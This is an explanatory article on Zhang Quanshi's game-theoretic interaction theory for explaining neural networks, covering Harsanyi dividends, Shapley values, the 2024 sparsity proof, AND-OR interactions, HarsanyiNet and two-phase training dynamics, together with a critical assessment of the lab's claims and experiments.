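# Zhang Quanshi's Zhihu Writings on Explaining Neural Networks through Interactions

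## Zhang Quanshi, his Zhihu posts and the ideas behind them

Zhang Quanshi (张拳石) is a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on explainable AI, the research that tries to show why a trained model produces its outputs. He studies deep neural networks, which are layered programs that learn millions or billions of numerical settings from examples. Nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those settings. Since about 2020, Zhang's lab has built a theory that splits a network's output into interactions. An interaction is the part of the output that appears only when all the inputs in a group are present together. The lab measures it with a formula from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how partners share a joint gain. The lab publishes its papers in English, mostly at machine-learning conferences, and many have a companion piece in Chinese on Zhihu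 (知乎), a question-and-answer site.

### From image networks to game theory

According to Zhang's own short biography, Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in machine intelligence from Peking University in 2009, and a master's degree (2011) and a doctorate (2014) from the University of Tokyo under Ryosuke Shibasaki. Zhang then held a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Los Angeles, under the computer-vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu. In Shanghai, Zhang leads the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning. The university's record for one of the lab's papers, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), lists Zhang as an associate professor (副教授) in the School of Electronic Information and Electrical Engineering.

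Zhang's early papers were on convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition. An older profile, the John Hopcroft Center's *Quanshi Zhang*, lists this work from 2016 to 2018, most of it done with Zhu. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) is the best known. The stated aim was to turn what a trained network has learned into a "hierarchical and semantically interpretable model". In practice that meant finding the parts of an image network that respond to, say, an animal's head, and arranging them in a graph that a person can read. Such an explanation succeeds when people recognise the parts, but this doesn't establish that the parts account for the network's answer. In his later work, Zhang largely tries to find explanations that can be shown to account for it.

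Measurement first appears in the titles of Zhang's papers in 2019. The publication list at Shanghai Jiao Tong University includes *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, from October of that year, and *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, from June 2020 (distillation means training one network to copy another, usually larger, one). Game theory appears soon after, as in the paper list of Jie Ren, a doctoral student whose work with Zhang goes back to 2019. Ren's papers from 2019 and 2020 concern image networks and privacy. Those from 2021 include *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, on why some networks withstand small malicious changes to their inputs better than others. By 2023 Ren was writing about "sparse concepts" and the correct way to hide part of an input from a network.

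The appeal of game theory seems to have been that one quantity, the interaction, could help explain both what a network has learned and how well it performs on new or hostile inputs. Researchers had mostly studied these two questions separately. In their 2024 review, *Interpretability of Neural Networks Based on Game-theoretic Interactions*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues present interactions as the link between them, and also as a common standard for assessing fourteen existing explanation methods.

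This line of research has also received funding. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists projects on game-theoretic interactions (dated December 2024), a mathematical proof that concepts emerge in neural networks (December 2026), and a proof that symbolic explanations of networks are rigorous (November 2027). A prototype system for evaluating how interpretable large models are is also part of a trial with China Telecom's Shanghai branch. The dblp bibliography lists further theoretical papers through 2025, including *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*.

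### The posts on Zhihu

On Zhihu, anyone with an account can post a question, and other users write answers of any length, which readers can upvote. The site also hosts columns, where people and organisations publish long articles for followers. Fairly technical material finds readers there. For example, in *解读百度AutoDL* ("Decoding Baidu's AutoDL"), 邱 (2019) interviewed the head of Baidu's Big Data Lab about two new papers, one of which proved that networks converge when they learn in small enough steps. Jiqizhixin (机器之心), a Chinese AI news outlet, ran the interview in its verified Zhihu column. By September 2019 it had 41 upvotes, presumably from readers who could follow a convergence proof.

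Zhihu probably appeals to a researcher with a general thesis because an article there can combine ten papers into a single argument, while a conference paper has a page limit and usually presents one result. The researcher can also write in the language he teaches in, rather than in English, and readers can object in the comments. Zhihu articles aren't refereed, which makes it easier to publish sweeping claims and attacks on other people's methods.

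Mingjie Li, Qihan Ren (on a page titled *About Me*) and another of Zhang's doctoral students (on *Biography and Research Interests*) keep publication lists that together link nine papers to Zhihu posts. Two of these papers matter most for what follows. Qihan Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs*, give the theory's main mathematical result, and Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, test whether interactions should count as concepts.

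| Paper with a Zhihu post | Venue | Subject | Link on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* | ICLR 2021 | Dropout, the practice of switching off random units during training | Li |
| *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* | ICML 2021 | Sorting what a network has learned by complexity | Li |
| *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* | NeurIPS 2021 | How visual patterns form inside a network | Li |
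| *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* | ICLR 2022 | Which sizes of interaction networks struggle to learn | *About Me* |
| *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* | CVPR 2023 | Whether a few interactions account for the output | Li |
| *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* | ICML 2023 | Whether interactions behave like concepts | Li |
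| *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* | ICLR 2024 | Proof that interactions are few | *About Me* |
| *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* | NeurIPS 2024 | How interactions change during training | *About Me*; *Biography and Research Interests* |
| *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions…* | Preprint, 2024 | When a network starts to learn quirks of its training examples | *Biography and Research Interests* |

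The lists give no title, date or author for any post, so readers can tell from a link which paper a post presents, but not how the post is worded or whether Zhang or a student wrote it. The papers are a safer source for the exact claims. Every linked paper from 2022 onwards is about interactions, while Li's page has no Zhihu link for a 2022 paper with Zhang on a different subject, the complexity of the transformations that a network performs. The lab seems to have used Zhihu mainly to promote its theory of interactions.

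Jiqizhixin carries some of the same material on its own account. The student lists link to its coverage of Li and Zhang, of both 2024 papers on training dynamics, and of a 2025 preprint, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, that has no Zhihu link. Its site also hosts an earlier essay, *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模(一篇icml)* ("The interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modelling"). Writing in the first person, the essay's author introduces *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, a paper written with Microsoft Research Asia, which the university's list dates to June 2019. That paper measures how much information about each input word remains in a network's layers and does not use interactions. The demand for mathematics in place of empiricism therefore preceded the theory that was supposed to meet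 it.

Zhang and his collaborators also presented these ideas outside Zhihu. In late 2024, Qihan Ren gave a talk titled "Can inference logic of a neural network be faithfully explained as symbolic concepts?" at five American universities, after a remote version at Carnegie Mellon with Zhang. Deng (2025), a co-author, made a similar case in *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

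### Attribution, masking and the Shapley value

An attribution method explains a neural network's output by giving each input variable one score. If a bank's network rejects a loan application, for example, the method scores income, existing debt and years in the job to show the applicant what counted against them. The variables are words in a sentence, and pixels or patches in a photograph, where the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture.

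Many of these methods score a variable by estimating what the network would have produced without it. A network built to take five words can't take four, so the researcher replaces the missing word with a neutral value, called the baseline value, and runs the network again on this masked input. *DNN中的理论可解释性* ("Theoretical interpretability in DNNs"), lecture slides by a doctoral student at Beijing Institute of Technology (段, 2024), uses the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a novice. Each of the five words can be present or masked, which makes 2⁵ = 32 versions of the sentence. If *N* is the full set of words and *S* is the set left in place, then *v*(*S*) is the network's output, a single number, when baseline values replace every word outside *S*.

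This poses two difficulties. The number of versions doubles with each added variable, so a sentence of twenty words has more than a million. The choice of baseline can also cause problems. Black pixels, for example, are a poor way to represent missing content in a photograph of a black dog, and 段 asks on one slide whether the links between words in a context remain once some of the words are removed.

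The Shapley value turns all those outputs into one score per variable. It comes from the problem of how to divide pay among people who work together. In 段's version, three workers, here called A, B and C, earn 8, 4 and 2 when each works alone. A and B together earn 20, A and C earn 8, B and C earn 12, and all three earn 30. Shapley's method splits the 30 by adding the workers one at a time, crediting each with the resulting increase in earnings, and averaging each worker's credit over every possible order.

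| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 12.33 | 12.33 | 5.33 |

A and B each take about 41% and C takes about 18%. For any number of players the same average is

$$\varphi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{(|N|-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

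The bracket is what player *i* adds to the earnings of a team *S* already at work. The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly that team comes before *i*. When this is used to explain a network, the players are the input variables and the earnings are the network's output.

Researchers like this rule because it is the only one with four properties that most people would accept as fair:

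- The shares add up to the whole gain, *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅).
- Two players who add the same amount to every team receive the same share.
- A player whose contribution never depends on who else is there receives exactly that contribution.
- If two games merge into one by adding their payoffs, each player's shares add too.

The uniqueness holds once *v* is fixed. For workers, *v* is given by their actual earnings, but for a network it depends on the baseline the researcher picked, so two analysts with different baselines can both follow the rule and report different scores. Interactions are computed from the same masked outputs, so they also depend on the baseline.

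The final scores also don't show how well each pair works together, and this loss leads to Zhang's theory. A and B finish with equal shares, although A earns twice as much alone, because A and C get in each other's way (8 together, against 10 apart), while B and C do twice as well together as apart (12 against 6). Likewise, in the sentence about the novice, separate scores for "green" and "hand" can't show that the meaning belongs to the pair.

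Zhang's central claim is that, for any given input, a small number of interactions can reproduce a trained network's output on the enormous number of masked versions of that input, and that these interactions are therefore the basic patterns with which the network computes. The first part rests on proof and measurement, but the second is an interpretation, and the lab words it more carefully. Qihan Ren and colleagues write that one "can consider" interactions to be primitive inference patterns, and Li and Zhang concede that there was still no solid guarantee of the interactions' meaning when they began their tests.

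Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) complain in *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* that most explanation methods rest on intuition and trial, with no mathematical principle to derive them from. They call the search for a first-principles explanation the field's next core problem and describe it as still open. 段, whose slides cite only papers from Zhang's lab, says more bluntly that explanations in terms of human concepts can each be consistent but cannot corroborate one another. 段 also points out a risk in the programme, which is that if nobody can rigorously put a network into symbolic terms, no explanation at the level of human concepts can be fundamental, including Zhang's.

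## The theory: definitions, proofs and a worked example

Zhang's way of putting a network into symbolic terms starts from a formula that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1963, in a paper on bargaining. The Harsanyi dividend of a group is whatever its members produce together beyond what the smaller groups inside it already account for. For a neural network the group is a set *S* of input variables, and its dividend is the interaction:

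$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

As before, *v*(*T*) is the output with everything outside *T* masked. For a single word, the formula gives the output with that word minus the output with all words masked. For a pair, it gives the output with both words, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating addition and subtraction, so that nothing counts twice. The lab usually takes *v* to be the log odds of the right answer, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), which increases with *p*, the probability that the network assigns to that answer.

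The three workers from the pay example have dividends of 8, 4 and 2 on their own. The pairs add 8 for A with B, 6 for B with C and −2 for A with C, and the full team adds another 4. The dividends sum to the 30 that the team earns.

### Why interactions add up to the output

The sum comes out right for every team, not just the full one. For a network, this means that the interactions reproduce the output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with *n* variables:

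$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}I(S)\quad\text{for every }T\subseteq N$$

The lab calls this universal matching, and Qihan Ren and colleagues prove it in a few lines by replacing each *I*(*S*) on the right with its definition and counting how often each output *v*(*L*) appears. It appears once for every group that contains *L* and fits inside *T*, with a plus sign if the group adds an even number of variables to *L* and a minus sign if it adds an odd number. If *T* has two more variables than *L*, one such group adds nothing, two add one variable and one adds both, so the count is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. With *d* extra variables, the count is (1 − 1)ᵈ, which is also 0, so every output cancels except *v*(*T*), which appears once.

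The dividend is the only quantity with this property. There are as many groups as masked inputs, so requiring the sums to match uniquely determines each interaction in turn, from the smallest group upwards.

### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose an invented network scores the sentiment of a phrase, with positive numbers for praise. It outputs 0 when both words are masked, −1 when only "not" is visible, −2 when only "bad" is visible, and 1 for "not bad". The single words have interactions of −1 and −2. The interaction between the two words is 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. The three interactions add up to 1, the output for the full phrase.

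The Shapley values are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". A heat map would therefore leave "bad" blank, although the word takes part in two large effects: it lowers the score by 2 on its own, and it's half of the pair that raises the score by 4. Harsanyi's paper already contained the reason. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members:

$$\varphi(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

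"Bad" gets its own −2 plus half of 4, which is nothing. The same rule gives workers A and B their equal shares.

Now add a third word, "film", that never changes the output.

| Words in place | Output | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 1 | 4 |
| not, film | −1 | 0 |
| bad, film | −2 | 0 |
| not, bad, film | 1 | 0 |

Only three of the eight interactions are non-zero. When a variable is added to a group, the new group's interaction equals the original group's interaction computed with that variable always present, minus the same interaction computed with it always masked. For "film" these are equal, so every group that includes it has an interaction of zero. With eight words like "film" instead of one, 3 of the 1,024 interactions would be non-zero.

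### The 2024 sparsity proof

Nearly every word in a real sentence has some effect, so it isn't obvious that a trained network should have so few interactions. Qihan Ren and colleagues prove an upper limit on their number under three conditions. Here *ū*(*m*) is the average rise in output, compared with the fully masked input, over all the ways to leave exactly *m* variables unmasked.

- Limited group size: interactions among more than *M* variables are zero.
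- Rising confidence: *ū*(*m*) never falls as *m* grows.
- Gradual loss: if *m*′ is smaller than *m*, then *ū*(*m*′) is at least (*m*′/*m*)ᵖ times *ū*(*m*), for some positive constant *p*. With *p* = 1, for example, a network that sees half as many variables keeps at least half of its average confidence.

If all the network's derivatives above order *M* are zero, group size is limited to *M* variables. In a Taylor expansion of the output around the baseline, *I*(*S*) is the sum of the terms that involve every variable in *S* and no others. A term with more than *M* variables needs a derivative of order above *M*, so it is zero. Many networks are piecewise linear and, strictly speaking, don't have these derivatives. For these networks, one can use finite differences or assume the limit on group size directly, since the rest of the proof needs only that limit.

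The next step connects the averages to the interactions. Let *A*(*k*) be the total of all interactions among exactly *k* variables. Then, for *m* of at least *M*,

$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}q_{m,k}\,A(k),\qquad q_{m,k}=\frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}$$

The weight *q* is the chance that *m* randomly chosen survivors include a given group of *k*. Rising confidence keeps the left side at or above zero, and gradual loss keeps it at or below *m*ᵖ*ū*(1). Writing the equation for *m* = *n*, *n*−1, ..., *n*−*M* gives *M*+1 equations in *M* unknown totals. Ren and colleagues show that the leading parts of these totals cannot cancel in every equation at once, and conclude that each *A*(*k*) grows roughly like *n*ᵖ⁺ᵟ, where δ is a correction term.

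A small total can still hide many large interactions if positive and negative ones offset each other. Effects of 5, 5, −5 and −4 add up to only 1. The proof therefore brings in a cancellation ratio η(*k*), the total divided by the sum of the absolute values, which is 1/19 here. If an interaction counts as salient when its absolute value reaches a threshold τ, the number of salient interactions among *k* variables satisfies

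$$R(k)\le\frac{|A(k)|}{\tau\,|\eta(k)|}=O\!\left(\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta(k)|}\right)$$

For ten-word inputs to three language models, the bound averaged between 184 and 293 of the 1,024 possible interactions, about six or seven times the number the researchers counted.

The correction δ may not be small, because it depends on a quantity λ that the proof shows to be non-zero but doesn't bound away from zero. A tiny λ would make δ large. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, later summarizes the theorem and gives the bound as *n*^ξ/τ, with ξ usually between 1.9 and 2.2. This version is easier to read but omits the cancellation ratio.

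### AND-OR interactions

Harsanyi dividends are AND interactions, because each takes effect only when all its variables are present. They describe some simple behaviour badly. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose that either adjective alone lowers the score by 3, and that both together also lower it by 3. The AND interactions are then −3 for each adjective and +3 for the pair. The +3 only corrects for double counting, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the two adjectives together raise the score.

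Li and Zhang therefore add an OR interaction, which takes effect when at least one variable in the group is present:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(N\setminus T)$$

A single OR interaction of −3 replaces three AND interactions. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the group. If a network recognises sky from any one of ten blue patches, expressing this takes 1,023 AND interactions but only one OR interaction.

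Real networks presumably combine both kinds of interaction. Li and Zhang split each output *v*(*T*) into two parts, explain one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions, and search for the split that minimizes the sum of all absolute effects. They also let the explanation miss each output by up to about 5% of the difference between the outputs for the fully masked and complete inputs. Without some tolerance, noise would obscure the interactions among larger groups of variables. An interaction among ten variables combines 1,024 outputs, so if those outputs have independent random errors, the variance of the interaction's error is about 1,024 times that of a single output's error.

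The explanation is no longer unique, because there are now twice as many interactions as outputs to match, so infinitely many explanations fit perfectly. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give a toy function of five variables that needs four interactions under one split and six under another. They also ran the search twice on the same sentence and sentiment network (a version of BERT, an older language model), changing only the starting point. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions in each result overlapped.

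This is awkward for the claim that interactions are the patterns a network computes with, because there should be only one set of those patterns. Chen and colleagues say that matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness, meaning accuracy about what the model does. They therefore look for interactions that several networks trained on the same task have in common. This should give more stable results, but those results are evidence about the task more than about any one network. The method would exclude an interaction found in only one network, even if that interaction determined the network's answer.

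### What matching leaves open

The matching theorem holds for any function and uses no fact about neural networks. If a table contains 1,024 random numbers, one for each way to mask ten words, the dividends computed from it will reproduce every entry. This conversion of one list of 1,024 numbers into another is called a Möbius transform.

The lab reports that a logical model reproduces a network's output on every masked input. This is informative because the model uses few interactions, while a random table of outputs would need nearly all of its 1,024. If this sparsity holds, it is a real discovery about networks, and the argument then depends on how well the 2024 proof explains it.

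### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Qihan Ren and colleagues checked their conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They took 1,000 passages from a reading-comprehension dataset and masked ten meaningful words in each. Confidence rose as required in 84.5% to 89.9% of the samples, depending on the model. After updating their list of words to ignore, they reported an average *p* between 1.11 and 1.18 in the published version of the paper.

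These rates are probably higher than they would be without filtering. The researchers had discarded sentences for which the model predicted a word like "the", and those for which the complete input raised the output only slightly above that of the fully masked input. The rising-confidence condition seems most likely to fail on such sentences. The limit on group size excluded only the interaction among all ten words, because they set *M* to 9 for ten-word inputs.

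On the other hand, networks can have few interactions without meeting the conditions. "Not bad film" breaks the rule of rising confidence because the average output falls from 0 with no words in place to −1 with one, then rises to −0.67 with two and 1 with all three. It still has only three interactions. Real sentences that broke the rule also had few, with 43 to 80 salient interactions on average, compared with 29 to 51 for those that kept it. Sparsity therefore occurs in cases the proof doesn't explain, where something else must be keeping the number of interactions down.

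Ren and colleagues list several tasks for which the theory fails, including periodic functions and outputs with random noise. They also trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The answer cannot be determined if any digit is masked, and *p* was between 9.9 and 19.7. They say they aimed to find conditions that produce sparsity, not to guarantee it for every network.

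The cancellation ratio η is a bigger problem. Apart from the limit on group size, the conditions concern only averages, which only weakly constrain individual interactions. If we take a network that meets all three conditions and alter its outputs by random amounts that average to zero for each number of surviving words, no average changes, so no total *A*(*k*) changes. With *M* = 9 and ten words, all three conditions still hold, but almost every interaction below the top size is now non-zero, and only a small η distinguishes the altered network from the original.

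Ren and colleagues acknowledge this case and reply that the bound stays far below the number of possible groups unless η is exponentially small. But they overstate their result when they write that their theory guarantees sparsity "without a need of actually computing the interactions". Calculating η requires the absolute sizes of all the interactions, and anyone who has those can count the large ones directly.

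The lab has since revised the argument. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) drop the limit on group size, keep the condition of rising confidence, and replace gradual loss with smoothness, meaning that the average gain from each further variable changes only slowly. They calculate the new bound partly by simulation. For each setting, they generate 10,000 sequences of averages that meet both conditions and compute the smallest total effect that could produce each sequence. They then divide these totals by η and the permitted error.

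They still can't derive η, but they have measured it. It exceeded 0.1 in 96.6% of samples from language models, with a mean of 0.376, and in 86.9% of samples from image networks, with a mean of 0.247. A value of 0.1 makes the bound ten times as large as it would be with no cancellation, which is tolerable. So the result is best read as a conditional claim that interactions are few if confidence rises smoothly and cancellation is moderate. Cancellation has mostly been moderate in the networks tested so far.

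A bound that grows like a low power of *n* is impressive when 2ⁿ is very large, but exact computation takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, and the tests have stayed at around ten variables. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, point to faster algorithms for longer inputs. One of them, the Sparse Möbius Transform, is fast because it assumes that only a few interactions matter, so it can't independently test that assumption. The paper also repeats the three conditions from 2024 and calls them common, but on newer language models it tests sparsity itself, not the conditions.

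### Outputs and internal computation

Interactions depend only on the outputs *v*(*T*). If two networks give the same output on every masked version of an input, they have identical AND interactions for that input, even if one computes its outputs through fifty layers and the other looks them up in a table. A list of interactions therefore can't show which method a network uses.

The lab makes much the same point against other people's methods. Ren, Zhang and colleagues warn that a simple model may match a network's outputs well without using the same inference patterns. They think their own logical model avoids this problem because its interactions are few, match every masked output, recur across inputs, and each tend to push towards the same category wherever they appear. Requiring all four properties together is a much stricter test than matching alone, and a random table would fail it.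 But all four are still properties of outputs. As for the network's internals, they say that the function as a whole must "equivalently encode" an AND relationship, although no particular neuron does. It is hard to see what this adds to a description of the outputs.

Zhang, Ren and Lou contrast the approach with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual neurons and circuits do. They argue that interactions may be more fundamental because, unlike individual neurons, they carry over between models. But they also describe interactions as a projection of whatever patterns the network really uses, accept that other representations are possible, and concede that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". The theory therefore describes how an output responds to masking, and the stronger claim about how the network computes remains a hypothesis.

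*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues) extends the definition to intermediate layers and tracks which interactions emerge and which disappear as an input passes through the network. This can show the depth at which an interaction occurs, which outputs alone cannot, but it doesn't explain how the units in a layer produce the interaction.

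## Experiments on trained networks

Interactions can match any set of outputs, so matching a network's outputs is weak evidence about the network. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang ask whether interactions are "just a mathematical transformation". If they are more than that, they should be few, recur across inputs and across networks trained on the same task, and consistently count for or against a class.

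### Sparsity and transfer

Li and Zhang trained networks on six small tasks: tic-tac-toe endgames, indoor location from wifi signals, handwritten threes, eyeglasses in face photographs, birds against background, and 3D scans of objects. The networks were 95.7% to 100% accurate. To limit the number of variables, the researchers marked eight to ten parts on each photographed or scanned object, such as a motorbike's seat, light and front wheel, and treated each part as one variable.

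An interaction counted as salient if it had more than 5% of the strength of the strongest interaction in the same input. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions. The nine parts of an input form 512 possible groups, so about 4% to 16% of the groups were salient. This is sparse, though less so than talk of exponentially many interactions might suggest.

To test whether the same interactions recur across inputs, they raised the threshold to 10% and collected the most frequent salient interactions of one class into a "dictionary". A dictionary of 30 to 100 entries usually covered 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in an average input. For example, the group of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the motorbike score in all five scans shown. But 100 groups chosen at random out of 512 would cover about 20%, so some of this coverage would be expected by chance.

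Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another, and the strongest recurred most often. Randomly chosen groups usually overlapped by less than 5%. Random groups of the same sizes as the salient interactions would have made a fairer comparison. Of the 512 groups that can be formed from nine variables, nearly half have four or five members and only 45 have one or two. If trained networks' salient interactions tend to involve few variables, they will overlap more than random groups even when they have little else in common.

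Salient interactions were also fairly consistent in sign. On average, each had its more common sign in over 80% of the inputs where it appeared (the lowest possible figure is 50%).

The study's most persuasive results come from conditions that weakened the interactions or made them less consistent. When Li and Zhang gave some of the wifi training examples random labels, or added noise to the signals, interactions recurred less often and their direction became less consistent. They also recoloured the bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red, which let networks rely on colour alone, and interactions among several patches became weaker. In all these cases the interactions still added up to the output, so recurrence and consistency measure something about learning that matching the output can't.

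Zhang and colleagues repeated some of these tests in August 2026 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ten variables give 2,048 candidate AND and OR interactions. The average number of salient ones ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, with no clear dependence on model size. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the outputs on all 1,024 masked versions of an input with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers had extracted the interactions from those same outputs, so the R² measures how well 100 numbers summarize the 1,024 outputs and doesn't test whether they predict new ones.

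They also split the training photographs of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller image dataset, into two halves and trained the same type of network on each. More than 70% of the effect of single variables appeared in both networks, but only 32.75% of the effect of six-variable groups did. Overall, the networks shared less than half of the effect, 42.7% of the positive and 31.6% of the negative. They had trained long enough to overfit, which probably reduced the overlap, but the result still fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that good networks converge on the same interactions.

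### The choice of variables and baseline

An exact calculation on 25 variables would take 33.5 million runs of the network. Zhang and colleagues found even a simpler check on 25 image blocks impractical, so they merged the blocks into 13, which required 8,192 runs per image.

In the image experiments, everything outside the chosen variables stays visible, which affects the size of the measured interactions. Suppose a network responds only when five particular patches are all present, and the researcher picks two of them as variables. Because the other three always stay visible, the five-patch interaction is measured as an interaction between two patches. Findings that networks rely mostly on small groups may therefore understate how many parts of the input are involved.

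The baseline matters just as much. Take a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1:

| Baseline value | Effect of first input | Effect of second input | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

With a baseline of 0 the function has one interaction, and with the other two it has three. Li and Zhang used the dataset average for photographs and tables, zero for digits, and the centre of the object for 3D scans. These choices are sensible, but they used only one baseline per dataset, so their counts don't measure how much of the sparsity would remain with a different one. The lab has also used interactions to define what it considers the best baseline. If researchers choose a baseline because it gives tidy interactions, tidiness is no longer independent evidence about the network.

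### HarsanyiNet

One way to avoid the cost is to build a network that computes its interactions as it runs. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, assign each hidden unit a set of inputs. The unit drops to zero if any input in its set is masked, and nothing outside the set affects it. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units. If unit *u* has activity *z*, weight *w* and input set *R*, it contributes *wz* to the interaction of *R*, and the Shapley values follow from splitting each contribution equally:

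$$\varphi(i)=\sum_{u:\,i\in R_u}\frac{w_u z_u}{|R_u|}$$

One run gives every number in this formula, while sampling methods usually need thousands of runs for a fairly accurate estimate. Chen and colleagues checked the results against Shapley values calculated by brute force.

| Dataset | Variables in the check | Classification accuracy | Error in Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12 | 99.16% | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
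| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 12 | 89.34% | 6.88 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Census income | 12 | 84.57% | 2.18 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Yeast proteins | 8 | 59.91% | 3.36 × 10⁻⁸ |
| TV news commercials | 10 | 82.20% | 5.69 × 10⁻⁸ |

Errors this small come from computer rounding. DeepSHAP and FastSHAP, two approximations that also need only one run, had errors of 0.27 to 1.31 on the last three datasets. For images, brute force was possible only for 12 randomly chosen variables at a time. On whole images, the researchers found their heat maps almost identical to estimates from 20,000 masked versions.

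An older design, the shallow ShapNet, is also exact, but it allows interactions among only a few variables and reached just 20.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. HarsanyiNet's 89.34% is much higher, but still below what ordinary image networks could reach at the time.

HarsanyiNet can't explain a network already trained in the usual way. Its Shapley values are exact only for a baseline of zero, and on images that baseline applies to features from an early layer, not to the pixels. Each interaction corresponds to identifiable units because HarsanyiNet is built that way, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary networks work like this. They show that a network made of AND units can learn real tasks.

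### Learning in two phases

An interaction's order is the number of variables in its group. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024) reported that networks learn interactions of different orders at different times. Ren and colleagues then followed this process in image networks, versions of the language model BERT, and a network for 3D shapes. For images, they used ten random patches per image as variables.

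Before training, middle-order interactions dominate, as they would if the outputs were noise. If a network's outputs on ten variables were purely random, the total strength of its AND interactions would peak at order six, because there are many groups of six variables and the error in each interaction grows with the size of the group. In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions fade almost to zero while low-order ones strengthen. In the second phase, the network gradually learns larger interactions.

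The second phase begins at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss starts to widen. Loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and a widening gap is the usual sign of overfitting, when a network learns quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Ren and colleagues therefore infer that the network removes random patterns and learns simple, general ones in the first phase, then gradually starts to overfit in the second. Zhang and colleagues saw the same sequence in 2026 when they trained an image network for 256 passes through its data. After eight passes, almost all the effect came from low orders, especially one and two.

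The timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that large interactions cause overfitting. A stronger test would be to suppress them during training and see whether the gap shrinks. The researchers also rescale interaction strengths at each stage, so their charts show each order's share of the total, not whether large interactions grow in absolute terms.

Ren and colleagues also offer a mathematical account. They treat training as an attempt to fit the finished network's interactions, *w*\*, under noise of variance σ² that gradually declines. At any given noise level the best fit is

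$$\hat w=(J^\top J+2^n C)^{-1}J^\top J\,w^*$$

where *J* records which interactions each masked input triggers and *C* is a diagonal matrix with the entry 2ᵏσ² for an interaction of order *k*. This entry works as a penalty. It is 16 times as large for a group of six as for a pair, so heavy noise suppresses large groups most. As σ² falls they return, and at zero the solution is exactly *w*\*.

The resulting curves match the measured ones well, but the paper's word "predict" overstates this result, because the calculation uses *w*\* from the finished network and whichever σ² gives the closest match at each stage. The match shows that one declining number can describe the order in which interactions grow. The theory doesn't predict when the second phase will start, and it assumes that the noise declines.

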